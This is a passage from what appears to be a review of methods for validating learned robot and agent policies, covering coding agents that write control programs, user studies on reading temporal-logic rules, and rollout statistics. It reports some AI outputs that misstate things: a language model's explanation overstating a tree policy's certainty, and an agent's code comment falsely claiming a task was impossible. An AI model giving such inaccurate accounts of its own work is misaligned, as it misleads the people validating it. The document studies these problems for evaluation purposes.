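A plain English sentence is easier to read than any of these models, but it can describe the policy poorly. Qian and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to put their trees' decisions into words. One explanation called a situation in Ms. Pac-Man a "high-certainty scenario" for the agent because 99.7% of the recorded states in a leaf of the tree had the same action. That percentage measures how uniform the leaf is, not how certain the network was. The explanation presented the tree's path as the agent's reason.

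*Scheduling That Speaks* also uses a language model to explain a policy, but the policy is a short program, so a reader who doubts the explanation can compare it with the code that makes the decisions.

Some robot policies write text before they act, so the text could influence the action. The household robot policy π0.5 writes subtasks this way, but they may have little effect on its movements. If the robot picked up a plate in nearly every training recording that showed one, the network could learn the movement from the images alone, and the text would still match the movement almost all the time.

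Agreement between text and action is therefore weak evidence. A validator can test a driving policy the way π0.5 was tested, by changing only the text. Suppose the policy writes "slowing for the pedestrian" and brakes. If the car brakes just as hard when the validator changes the text to "road clear", the text was not controlling the brakes. The validator can also remove the pedestrian from the images and let the policy write a new reason. If the new reason still mentions a pedestrian, the text does not depend on what is in the road.

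A car that stops braking when the text changes has passed the first test, but its dependence on the text also creates a risk. If the policy writes "road clear" by mistake, the car may drive on even though its cameras plainly show a pedestrian.

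## How well do programs written by coding agents from demonstrations perform?

A coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and revises programs with little human help, can write a policy directly from recordings of an expert, whereas policy extraction needs a trained neural network to copy. Several research groups used coding agents this way in 2026 to program robots. The programs often outperformed a leading neural policy, and they are ordinary code that a person can at least try to read.

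### From fifty recordings to a program

In *Pixel Code Policy*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 50 demonstrations of each task. The demonstrations contain camera images, the positions of the robot's arms and grippers, and the target positions for each movement, all recorded 15 times a second. The agent's instructions are the same for every task and prohibit neural networks in the finished program.

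The program has separate functions for perception, planning and motion:

z = f(o, m)

(k, m′) = g(z, s, m)

a = h_k(z, s; φ)

The perception function f reduces the current images o to a few measurements z, using stored information m from earlier images when useful. The planning function g uses the measurements and the robot's state s to determine the current stage k of the task, and updates the stored information. The motion function for that stage, h_k, outputs the next 16 target positions, enough for about a second of movement. The symbol φ stands for numbers fitted to the demonstrations, such as colour thresholds.

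In one task, the robot inserts a narrow pin into a small hole. The program finds the hole by searching the image for a patch that resembles a stored picture. It estimates the pin's direction by finding the line along which the pin's pixels are most spread out. Both techniques are old, and each call to the program takes less than 19 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

The agent writes the program in five steps:

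1. It divides the task into stages and lines up the same stage across the recordings. It uses events such as grasps and releases to do this, because the demonstrations differ in speed.
2. It writes code to measure the visual features that each movement depends on.
3. It fits the movements to some of the demonstrations. It can calculate them from the measurements by regression, average the recorded movements from similar scenes, or shift and rotate one recorded movement to match the object's new position.
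4. It runs the program on the remaining demonstrations, compares the output with the expert's movements, and revises the code where they differ.
5. When these tests no longer lead to changes, it fits the numbers again using all 50 demonstrations.

The agent does all this without a robot or a simulator. The comparison in step 4 covers only states the expert visited, so it does not test for distribution shift.

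Fitting a program's numbers separately makes sense because language models are better at writing the program's structure than at choosing exact values. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to write controllers for simulated robots. When a separate program tuned the numbers, the reward for a four-legged robot rose from 62.1 to 181.3.

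### Results against a neural policy

Jiang and colleagues compared the programs with π0.5, the vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, which they fine-tuned for the real tasks. Each method had 20 trials on each of 15 tasks, from the same starting positions. The programs succeeded in 84.7% of trials and π0.5 in 41.7%. These are some of the individual results:

| Real task | π0.5 | Program |
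| --- | --- | --- |
| Insert a small pin | 5/20 | 19/20 |
| Fit nested dolls together | 1/20 | 17/20 |
| Find and stack a matching mahjong tile | 1/20 | 15/20 |
| Turn one layer of a Rubik's cube | 4/20 | 13/20 |
| Insert a battery | 13/20 | 17/20 |
| Fold a garment | 16/20 | 19/20 |

The gap was especially wide on tasks that require memory, where the programs succeeded in 91% of trials and π0.5 in 34%. In one of these tasks, a person shuffles three cups and the robot has to pick the one that hides a ball. The program tracks the cup and stores its position, while π0.5 acts on its current images, which do not show where the ball is once the shuffling stops. Such tasks are hard for any policy without memory, and a neural policy with memory might do much better.

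The second comparison used RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, with 100 test scenes per task. The programs averaged 78.24% and π0.5 averaged 70.66%. The programs did better on 28 tasks and π0.5 on 18, with four ties. The largest differences in each direction were:

| Simulated task | π0.5 | Program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place cans in a plastic box | 31% | 95% |
| Hand over a block | 30% | 93% |
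| Click a bell | 31% | 90% |
| Place a pair of shoes | 70% | 32% |
| Turn a switch | 52% | 32% |
| Shake a bottle horizontally | 99% | 80% |

The losses follow no obvious pattern. The programs were better at stacking three blocks (86% against 77%) but worse at stacking three bowls (72% against 81%).

The two methods were not compared under equal conditions in RoboTwin. The π0.5 scores came from the benchmark's public leaderboard, and a single π0.5 model was trained on all 50 tasks, whereas each program handles only one. π0.5 also received images from the robot's wrist cameras, which the programs did not use. It output joint positions, while the programs output gripper positions and relied on a motion planner to compute the joint positions. Any of these differences could have affected the scores.

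The programs also benefited from selection, because the agent wrote three for each task and the researchers kept the one that did best in validation trials. They then tested that program, unchanged, in separate trials. A developer who generated only one program should therefore expect somewhat worse results than these averages. The selection was rough in RoboTwin because it used only five scenes, and a program that works 80% of the time would succeed in all five about a third of the time.

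The average for the real tasks also leaves out a sixteenth task, tying a knot, on which the original program never succeeded. Including that 0% would have lowered the average to about 79%. After the agent received feedback on the failures, a revised program succeeded 55% of the time. Similar feedback raised the success rate for pouring milk and moving the cup from 65% to 80%.

### How much do the programs depend on the recordings?

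For pin insertion, Jiang and colleagues repeated the whole process with fewer demonstrations. The program written from one demonstration never succeeded, the one from ten succeeded in 50% of trials, and the one from 50 succeeded in 95%. With one demonstration, the agent could not check whether a visual feature would still work when the objects moved. With ten, it found more reliable features, but the fitted movements were too inaccurate for a tight hole.

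Programs written from 50 recordings still could not handle every change in appearance. The towel-folding program identified the towel by its dark-blue colour, so the agent had to rewrite that part for a light-blue towel, using just one new demonstration. The revised program also folded a green towel that was in none of the recordings. Two other programs needed one new demonstration each to work in a dark room with a moving lamp. The RoboTwin comparison did not test such changes, since its demonstrations and test scenes were both of the benchmark's "clean" type.

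The programs handled longer tasks better. The demonstrations of the cup game contained one to three swaps, but the program tracked the right cup through much longer shuffles. It uses the same tracking code for every swap, so the number of swaps matters little.

### Can a few demonstrations be enough?

Other systems use fewer recordings and let the coding agent practise. The success rates below come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the systems.

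| | Demonstrations per task | Practice while writing the program | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel Code Policy | 50 | None | 84.7% on 15 real tasks |
| ENCORE | 3 | Simulator, 15 starting states | 96.3% on 60 simulated tasks |
| RAPID | 1 video | Simulator built from the video | 75.9% on 8 simulated tasks |
| ACE-CaP-0 | As requested by the agent | Real robot, with a simulator if needed | 92.1% on 8 real tasks |

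*Encore* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same coding agent with three demonstrations and with none on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves the objects or rewrites the instruction in familiar tasks. The finished programs succeeded in 96.3% of runs with demonstrations and 94.9% without. The difference was much larger for first drafts, which succeeded at least once on 29 of the 60 tasks with demonstrations and on only one without. So on these tasks, the demonstrations mainly reduced the number of attempts the agent needed.

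The final difference between working with and without demonstrations was 43 runs out of 3,000, fewer than the 50 runs that a single task could change. In one task, the robot had to open a bottom drawer whose handle was too low to grip. The demonstrations showed people opening the middle drawer by pulling outwards and pressing down. The agent used the same movement on the bottom drawer, and its program succeeded in all 50 test runs. Without demonstrations, the agent tried 33 versions, and its final program never succeeded. The reverse happened when the robot had to put a plate on a cabinet. The agent with demonstrations gave up after 11 versions and succeeded in none of the 50 runs, while the agent without them kept trying until it found a grasp that worked, and succeeded in all 50.

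Demonstrations mattered more when the instruction did not state the goal fully. For example, one task in RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, is to build a tower from blocks and boards, but only one particular tower is accepted. On ten tasks, many of them vague in this way, the programs succeeded in 95 of 450 runs with three demonstrations and in none without. No program succeeded at six other tasks that need very precise contact, such as plugging in a charger.

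*RAPID* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts from one video of a person doing the task. The coding agent infers a test of success for each stage, builds a simulated copy of the scene, and revises its program until it passes the tests in that scene and in variations of it. The eight tasks involve objects that the robot cannot pick up straight away. For example, it may have to flip a box against a wall to expose an edge it can grip. The programs succeeded in 75.9% of new scenes, but in only 53.2% when the agent had practised without the variations. Programs from an earlier coding agent, which received the true success signal during practice, succeeded in 14.6%.

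RAPID's success tests are useful to a validator because each one is a short specification. The test for flipping an object checks that the object has turned through the requested angle, still rests on its support near the wall, and has stopped moving. But the agent infers the tests and writes the program from the same video, so if it misinterprets the goal, the program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing. The program doesn't specify exact movements either. It scores possible movements by how well they achieve a stage, and a search picks one when the robot runs. As with a learned reward, someone who reads the program has to run it to see how the arm will move.

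In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), the coding agent decides when to ask for help, and a person then guides the robot's arms through the task. The finished programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials on eight real tasks. On inserting a charger, a program written with demonstrations on request succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, compared with 16 of 30 for a program written with all the guidance given at the start. The researchers ran the writing process only once under each condition, so luck could explain much of the difference.

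### Can a person read these programs?

Across the 50 RoboTwin tasks, the median program by Jiang and colleagues had 320 lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines. That is less than half as long as the 680-line landing program that GRAIL produced from human flights. Each program by Jiang and colleagues is also the policy itself, so a reader does not have to check how closely it matches the policy, as they would with a surrogate model.

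But the line count leaves out the fitted numbers. A chunk of movement for a two-armed robot has 16 steps with 16 values each, or 256 values. If a motion function predicts these directly by regression, each input measurement needs 256 coefficients, so ten measurements need 2,560. A reader can easily follow the line of code that multiplies them but learns little from it about the resulting movement. If the function instead averages recorded movements, the recordings become part of the policy, and a reader would have to examine them too.

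The perception and planning code is easier to check. A person can draw the program's measurements on the camera image to see whether it found the right hole. The planning code specifies what must happen before the robot moves to the next stage, so a validator could see, for example, whether the toast program checks that the bread is in the toaster before pressing the lever.

When the knot-tying program failed, the researchers gave the coding agent a written description or a video of the failure, and the agent found the fault and rewrote the code. This shows that a language model can repair such programs, but it is weaker evidence that people can, because they may find 320 lines of image processing much harder to follow. None of these experiments tested whether people could find faults in the code.

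One of the programs published by Kang and colleagues shows how comments can mislead a reader. The agent that failed to open the bottom drawer wrote at the top of its program that the arm could not engage the handle. It cited measurements, such as a slot behind the handle narrower than the robot's fingers. This conclusion was false, because the other program opened the same drawer with the same arm. The code, however, tries only the middle and top drawers, so a reader who knew that the task was to open the bottom one could see that the program would fail.

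A copied habit might also be easier to spot in code than in a neural network. In tic-tac-toe, one agent's program copied the demonstrators' pauses between turns and ran out of time, winning only 5 of 50 test runs. Another agent, which saw only still images from the same demonstrations, won 21. A program that pauses usually contains an explicit instruction to wait, which a reader could question and remove.

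Reading a program in advance is useful only if the program determines what the robot does. In *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent controlled the robot throughout each task, without demonstrations, and succeeded in 87.0% of runs on LIBERO-PRO. The agent writes new code during every run, so there is no finished program to approve beforehand. *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) left a robot's control program unchanged but used neural networks to correct its actions, which raised the success rate on a simulated slalom course from 63.67% to 97.67%. A validator who read only the program would not know which actions the networks would change, or how.

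### Setting the structure in plain English

*InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) lets people without programming experience decide how a policy should work. A person gives instructions such as "slow down before turns", and a language model turns them into a small program with named quantities and unknown numbers. The person's demonstrations then determine those numbers.

If the instruction is to keep a steady speed, the program subtracts the current speed from a desired speed and multiplies the difference by a constant to set the throttle. If the demonstrations lead to a desired speed of 60 and a constant of 0.01, a car travelling at 40 gets a throttle of 0.01 × (60 − 40) = 0.2. The program's connections all come from the instructions or from the language model's general knowledge, so it has fewer chances to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a brake lamp.

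In a study with 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience of developing AI, each participant taught a simulated car to race. Half used InterPReT and half gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. Participants decided for themselves when to stop. On the track they had used for teaching, the two kinds of policy were about equally fast, at 51.5 and 49.6 track tiles per second. InterPReT did better in less familiar conditions:

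| Test | InterPReT's advantage (tiles per second) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten new tracks | 8.1 | 1.8 to 14.4 |
| Same track, unusual starting positions | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.0 |
| Same track, random disturbances to the controls | 11.0 | 1.6 to 20.4 |

The intervals are wide because each group had only 17 people, but all three results favour InterPReT. Its users also needed just over half as much demonstration data. Both the instructions and the structure seem to have helped. Zhu and colleagues used the same participants' data to train a structured program without the instructions, and a neural network that used the instructions only to choose its inputs. Both were slower than InterPReT in every test.

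Participants read an English summary of the policy, not its code. One learned from the summary that the policy detected corners using a quantity called "border", and then told the car to accelerate fully whenever border was below 0.4. The language model added exactly that condition to the program. But the summaries did not seem to help people predict how well the policy would drive on new tracks. The policies of InterPReT's users drove better there than the other group's, but InterPReT's users did not expect significantly better driving than the other group did. The study did not test whether participants could find faults in the policies.

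A summary can also be wrong about the finished policy, because the language model writes it before the policy's numbers are fitted to the demonstrations. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe how this can happen in *Iterative Policy Structure Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis*. A language model may add a term meant to steer against a spin, but in sharp turns an expert may steer in the direction the car is rotating. Fitting the term to those demonstrations can reverse its effect and make the car swerve from side to side, even though the description still says that the term prevents spinning.

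Their method checks for such mismatches by having the language model write tests of the named quantities and run them on rollouts. In one test, the car steered back towards the centre in only 14.9% of the steps when it was off the track, so the language model added a stronger correction for that situation. Across ten repeats of the car-racing experiment, revisions of this kind raised the average score from 766.5 to 882.0, slightly above the human demonstrations' 871.0. The language model did all the testing and rewriting, but a validator could write similar tests for any quantity whose name states what it is supposed to do.

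## Can people find an agent's faults by reading a model of it?

Researchers often describe rules, trees and short programs as readable without testing whether people can use them. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret rules written in temporal logic. None of the papers tested this claim with anyone outside the research team, so Siu and colleagues ran an experiment to test it.

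### Approving the rules of a game

The study's participants were 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who do not move. Participants saw the starting positions and the rules the blue team would obey, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed those rules would win.

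The rules were in signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits to words such as "always" and "eventually". Suppose that, in a simpler game, a robot wins by reaching a flag within 30 steps without ever coming closer than two squares to a red player. Its rules are

G[0,20](distance ≥ 2) ∧ F[0,30](at flag)

Within the bracketed range, G means "at every step" and F means "at some step". A robot that heads straight for the flag along a safe path obeys the rules and wins. But a robot could also wander, pass right beside the red player at step 25 and reach the flag at step 28. It would obey both rules and still lose, because the safety rule stops applying after step 20. Someone who pictured only the direct, safe route would approve these rules by mistake.

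Participants saw some rule sets as formulas like this one, some as English text with one condition per line, and some as decision trees. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph, much shorter than those of any real system.

### What a score of 45% means

On average, participants judged 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They had three possible answers: the rules are valid, no plan can obey them, or they allow blue to lose. Random guessing would score about 33%, but half of the rule sets were valid, so always answering "valid" would score 50% on average.

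Such a person would also catch no faults, so a validator needs to know how people did on the faulty rule sets. Participants gave more right answers than wrong ones when the rules were valid, but the reverse was true when the rules allowed blue to lose. Both differences were large. This approval bias may arise because people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. The payment scheme may have contributed, since participants earned money for each correct answer but lost nothing for approving a bad rule set.

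Unfamiliar symbols cannot fully explain the low scores. Participants preferred the English text but were not significantly more accurate with it than with the formulas or the trees. The length and nesting depth of the rules also had no significant effect, although the lengths ranged only from 17 to 49 symbols. Even a very short model that meets Wallace's requirement of low complexity can therefore be hard to check.

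People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28) and their scores varied widely. The 13 people most familiar with the field were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. A validator therefore can't use an expert's confidence to decide which approvals to trust. Siu acknowledged to MIT News that even specialists don't usually train for this kind of checking. Siu and colleagues suggest that experience of finding ways round rules, as auditors have, might be more useful than experience of writing them.

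### Does drawing examples help?

The participants may have needed more practice or better tools. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested active learning, a teaching method in which people work with the material instead of only reading it. Its 55 participants each judged ten rule sets for a game much like the simpler one above.

One group only read the rules. The other two also drew paths for the robot before answering. They had to draw three paths that obeyed the rules and won before calling a rule set valid, or one path that obeyed the rules and lost before calling it invalid. In one of these two groups, a program checked each path and rejected any that broke the rules.

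| | Accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the groups did not differ significantly. Only 13 to 15 people per group remained after the researchers excluded those who gave up, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. It also lasted a single session, while much of the evidence for active learning comes from whole courses.

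The rise from 45% to 65% looks larger than it is, because participants now had only two possible answers and guessing alone would score 50%. As a rough comparison, suppose people know the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guess the rest at random. The two scores then give

k + (1 − k)/3 = 0.45, so k ≈ 0.18

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.65, so k = 0.30

On this crude measure, people knew the answer less than a third of the time in both experiments.

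The approval bias did not reappear. Whether a rule set was valid had no significant effect on how often people judged it correctly. But in the group without feedback, 34% of the drawn paths broke the rules they were supposed to obey. When the rules were invalid, people who answered correctly were less likely than those who answered incorrectly to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules. Some may therefore have rejected an invalid rule set for the wrong reason, by drawing a losing path that the rules did not allow.

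One participant had a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot wanted to get caught. If the rules left the robot no way to get caught, the participant checked whether it could run out of time. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could help by automatically showing people such edge cases, in which the robot obeys the rules but defeats their purpose.

### Common misreadings of temporal logic

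Some mistakes come from misunderstanding a single word. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) became interested in this after two of them heard a robotics talk in which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the introduction to linear temporal logic. The rule ¬enter **U** cleared, or "never enter the zone until cleared", is written in this simpler language, which has no numerical time limits. For *Little Tricky Logic*, they surveyed students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used the language before.

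Many participants misread "until". Some thought that the second condition never had to come true. Others thought that the first condition had to stop holding when the second began, a misreading that Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, set beside the correct one in a later talk. The three readings give different verdicts on the same agent:

| Reading of the rule | Agent waits outside and clearance never comes | Agent gets clearance but stays outside |
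| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard meaning | Breaks the rule | Obeys the rule |
| Clearance need not come | Obeys the rule | Obeys the rule |
| Agent must enter when cleared | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |

In one survey of 57 students, half made the mistake in the second row when translating formulas into English. Nine of 11 students in a later survey and two of the researchers made the same mistake.

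"Eventually" also causes trouble. Greenman and colleagues asked people to write a formula requiring a red light to be on in just one state, which could come anywhere in the sequence. A common wrong answer was

eventually(Red and after(always(not Red)))

where "after" means "in the next state". This seems to say that the light comes on and then stays off. But suppose the light goes off, on, off, on, and then stays off for good. In the fourth state, the light is on and never comes on again. "Eventually" needs only one such state, so the formula accepts this sequence even though the light came on twice. The people who wrote it seem to have assumed that "eventually" refers to the first time the light comes on. A correct version is

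(not Red) until (Red and after(always(not Red)))

which keeps the light off until its only appearance. Two formal-methods researchers and 15 students made this kind of mistake. If the formula were about calling the control tower instead of a light, the wrong version would pass a pilot agent that called twice, which Wallace would count as a duplication error.

People were better at reading formulas than writing them. Researchers got 15% of translations into English wrong and 28% of translations into logic. Students got about 23% and 47% wrong. A validator who reads rules that a program has learned has the easier of these two jobs, but must also work out what behaviour the rules allow. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the part of the data in which people judged whether one given sequence obeyed a formula. Those scores were higher than in the capture-the-flag experiment, where people had to consider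 every sequence that the rules allowed. The comparison is not exact, because the students and researchers had more training than the capture-the-flag participants and only two possible answers.

The same group has since built an online tutor that generates questions from these known misreadings. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) report that about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions by April 2025 and got 23% of them wrong. The most common mistake was to assume an "always" that was not there. For example, the formula for "if the engine is on, the headlight will eventually come on" applies only to the first moment unless it begins with "always", so it would not cover an engine that started a minute later. These figures show which mistakes persist, but an overall error rate can't show how much the practice helped.

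### Judging an agent by watching it

A validator could watch the agent instead of reading formulas. This works badly if the validator sees the agent only in familiar situations, as Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) found in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*. Their agent had learned to reach a goal in a four-room building, always starting in the same room. It usually succeeded from that room but failed from some of the others.

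Online workers watched ten videos of the agent and then answered questions about what it would do from new starting points. Two groups saw runs from the usual room. One group's runs were chosen at random, and the other's included the moments when the agent was most certain of its next action. A third group saw runs in which a separate program moved the agent to a random place it could reach before the agent took over. Frost and colleagues call these runs counterfactual trajectories.

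| | Picks the agent's behaviour from three videos | Predicts success or failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random runs | 4% | 63% |
| Most certain moments | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual trajectories | 36% | 69% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

On the first task, people who watched counterfactual trajectories did significantly better than those who watched other videos, but only about as well as guessing. The other videos had misled people into doing worse than that. One of the wrong answers always showed a successful run, and people who had repeatedly watched the agent succeed probably expected it to succeed again. On the second task, the differences were not significant. Each agent in that task could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so if the questions covered the rooms equally, always predicting failure would have scored 75%, better than any group did.

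Another possibility is to teach people about the agent's mistakes. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people to predict the paths of two simulated robots. One was a taxi that lost points for driving through mud, so people had to work out when it should take a detour. After watching correct demonstrations, one group predicted new paths, and another also explained its predictions. A third group saw a wrong path based on a common mistake by earlier participants, and had to explain and correct it.

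The groups did not differ significantly in a test straight afterwards or in a second test about a day later, which 30 people took. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the other group got slightly worse, but this could also be chance. People whose explanations mentioned costs and trade-offs generally predicted better than those who copied earlier demonstrations, but only two people mainly copied, so this comparison is weak. Reasoning about costs and trade-offs is similar to inverse reinforcement learning, and it makes sense that it would transfer better to new maps.

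### Letting people choose what to watch

A tool can let people search for the behaviour they want to see instead of choosing videos for them. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) does this for a simulated car on a motorway. A user picks conditions from menus, such as "starts in lane 1 behind another car" and "ends in lane 4". The program turns these into a temporal logic formula and finds matching clips, so the user never has to read the formula.

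People without training in logic learned to use it quickly. After about ten minutes of instruction, the 38 people in the analysis matched queries to clips or descriptions. They got about 90% right on four of the six questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of their mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from ignoring a condition on what happened during the clip.

Amitai and colleagues then planted a fault. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash into other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to find what triggered the change. They all first saw two examples of the fault and suggested possible triggers. Eight then investigated with the search tool, while five watched clips that a program had selected as important.

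| Average score out of 3 | First guess | Final answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search tool | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Preselected clips | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Four of the eight students with the search tool identified the exact trigger of a fault they knew existed, compared with one of the five who had preselected clips. The second group had started with better guesses, but three of its members abandoned the right answer because they could not find clips to test it. The tool seems to have helped people test their ideas, although the groups are too small to be sure.

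### Four different tasks

These experiments ask people to do different things, so a good result on one task does not show that people can do another:

| Task | What the person has to work out | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the agent's behaviour | What it will do in one situation | Frost and colleagues: 36% at best, with chance at 33% |
| Investigate a known fault | When the fault occurs | Amitai and colleagues: four of eight found the exact trigger |
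| Compare two agents | Where they differ | Wallace: five programmers found faults faster with a report of the differences |
| Approve a whole rule set | Whether every run it allows is acceptable | Siu and colleagues: 45%; Hurley and colleagues: 65% |

Someone could correctly predict that a pilot agent will call the tower before each of a hundred ordinary landings without knowing what it does when the radio fails. Comparing it with another agent would not help if both landed unannounced when the radio failed, because a comparison shows only their differences. Wallace's programmers had a correct agent to compare with and knew the other had a fault. Someone deciding whether to approve a new agent often has neither advantage.

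Approval is hardest because one bad run is enough to make it wrong. If a robot can move in four directions at each of 30 steps, there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible sequences of moves, too many for a person to check one by one. In the game, software could search for a losing run because winning has an exact definition. Hurley and colleagues needed that definition to mark the answers, but they intend winning to represent goals that are hard to define, such as completing a task safely. For those goals, a program can generate unusual runs that obey the rules, but a person still has to decide which are acceptable. Roy and Huang's method of learning rules from questions about individual runs divides the work in much the same way.

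### Can a language model help the reader?

Language models can explain formulas in ordinary English. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes having non-experts check formulas as a central challenge. It proposes that the language model link each part of a written requirement to the matching part of the formula, and discusses showing the formula as a timeline. This could help people catch a missing "always" or a misunderstood "until". It might help them less in deciding whether to approve the rules, because Siu and colleagues found that an English version of the rules did not significantly improve people's judgments. Their translation was mechanical, though, and a good explanation could also point out what the rules fail to prevent.

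In *PAT-Agent* (2025), people used a language model to help build formal models of systems such as a file store. About 30% had used the modelling software or its language before. Those who worked with the language model said the interface made it easy to inspect and change parts of the result. But they were building models from clear descriptions, not deciding whether someone else's rules were safe.

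A tool can also show example behaviours. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a program that does this for formulas in signal temporal logic. The researchers used it to correct their own formulas for dangerous driving situations, and found it useful even though they had a background in logic. This is encouraging, but they already knew what the formulas were supposed to mean.

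A more direct test would show people valid and faulty rule sets, with and without a language model's explanation, and count how many faults they catch and how many valid sets they wrongly reject. Both counts matter because a fluent explanation could make faulty rules sound sensible, so people might approve even more of them.

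## What can validation establish for each kind of model?

People who read an agent's rules often approve faulty ones, so a validator also needs evidence that does not depend on reading them. Rollouts can provide this evidence for any policy, because they require only a way to run the policy and recognise a failure. Formal proof, monitoring and behaviour measures can cover situations that rollouts miss, but each has further requirements, such as equations for the environment.

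### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose a policy fails in a share *p* of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 300 successes and no failures, a validator can rule out every *p* that would make this result less than 5% likely. The limit is the value of *p* at which

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

After 300 runs without a failure, the validator can be 95% confident that the policy fails in no more than about 1% of runs. For *n* runs without a failure, this limit is approximately 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

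For a policy that fails more often, the validator can calculate a range around the observed success rate. The Wilson interval, a standard choice, contains every rate *p* for which

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p̂* is the observed rate. For 17 successes in 20 trials, the range is roughly 64% to 95%. Jiang and colleagues' battery-insertion program had exactly this score, while π0.5 succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, which gives a range of 43% to 82%. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about 27% of the time. The battery task alone is therefore weak evidence that the program was better, and the case for the programs rests on all the tasks together.

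### Why the numbers do not carry over to new conditions

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that future runs will come from the same mix of conditions. In a simulator with no randomness, 300 runs of a deterministic policy from one starting state are really one run repeated. The overall failure rate also depends on how common each condition is:

failure rate = Σ (share of runs in condition *c*) × (failure rate in condition *c*)

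Suppose a pilot agent always lands unannounced when the radio fails but otherwise flies perfectly. If the radio fails on one flight in 1,000, the agent has a 74% chance of completing 300 flights without a fault. The 1% limit is correct for those conditions. But if the agent moves to an airfield where the radio fails on 5% of flights, it will land unannounced on 5% of them, and the validator would have seen no sign of this in the original 300 flights.

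Running 300 test flights with a failed radio would expose the fault, but someone has to think of that condition first. Retraining raises a similar problem because it produces a new policy that the old runs did not test.

### A carefully designed test

Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) shows how much work a fair comparison takes. The researchers trained a large behaviour model, which is a policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks, on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations. They then fine-tuned it for individual tasks and compared the fine-tuned policies with policies trained on only one task.

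They planned 50 real runs or 200 simulated ones for each combination of task, policy and test condition. If a policy succeeds half the time, 50 runs give a range of about 37% to 63%, and 200 runs narrow it to 43% to 57%. They also took several precautions with the real robots:

- The people running the tests did not know which policy was in control.
- They ran every policy from one arrangement of objects, in random order, before moving to the next arrangement. A change in the lighting would therefore affect all the policies about equally.
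- An image laid over the camera view showed them where to place each object.
- They answered yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people rechecked about 27% of the runs and disagreed about success in 2.3% of those.

That last figure is low enough for comparing policies that succeed about half the time, but it would be too high for a test meant to show a failure rate below 1%, because scoring mistakes could outnumber the real failures.

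The researchers also tested the policies with changed lighting, textures and camera positions. Of 16 simulated tasks, the fine-tuned model was significantly better than the single-task policy on 3 under normal conditions and on 10 under the changed conditions. New conditions do not always worsen performance. When the task was to turn a cup upside down, the robot running the fine-tuned model never moved from its starting position in 89 of 200 normal runs, but it did not freeze this way under the changed conditions.

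Toyota's researchers avoided changes that would make a large share of runs fail, because such runs reveal little about which policy is better. A validator deciding whether a robot is safe would want to see those failures. The ranges also cover only the policies tested, and retraining on the same data could produce a better or worse policy. The researchers warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because their samples are too small.

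### Turning a tree into constraints

Rollouts test a sample of the possible starting states, but a proof can cover all of them. Decision trees suit such proofs well because the tests on the way to a leaf are inequalities that mark out a region of states, and the policy takes the same action everywhere in that region. If the environment follows simple equations, a program can also calculate the next state.

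Bastani and colleagues did this for the 31-node tree that VIPER extracted for their simplified Pong. Suppose one leaf moves the paddle left by one unit whenever the ball is to its left. With *x* as the ball's horizontal position, *v* as its horizontal speed and *x*ₚ as the paddle's position, the constraint is

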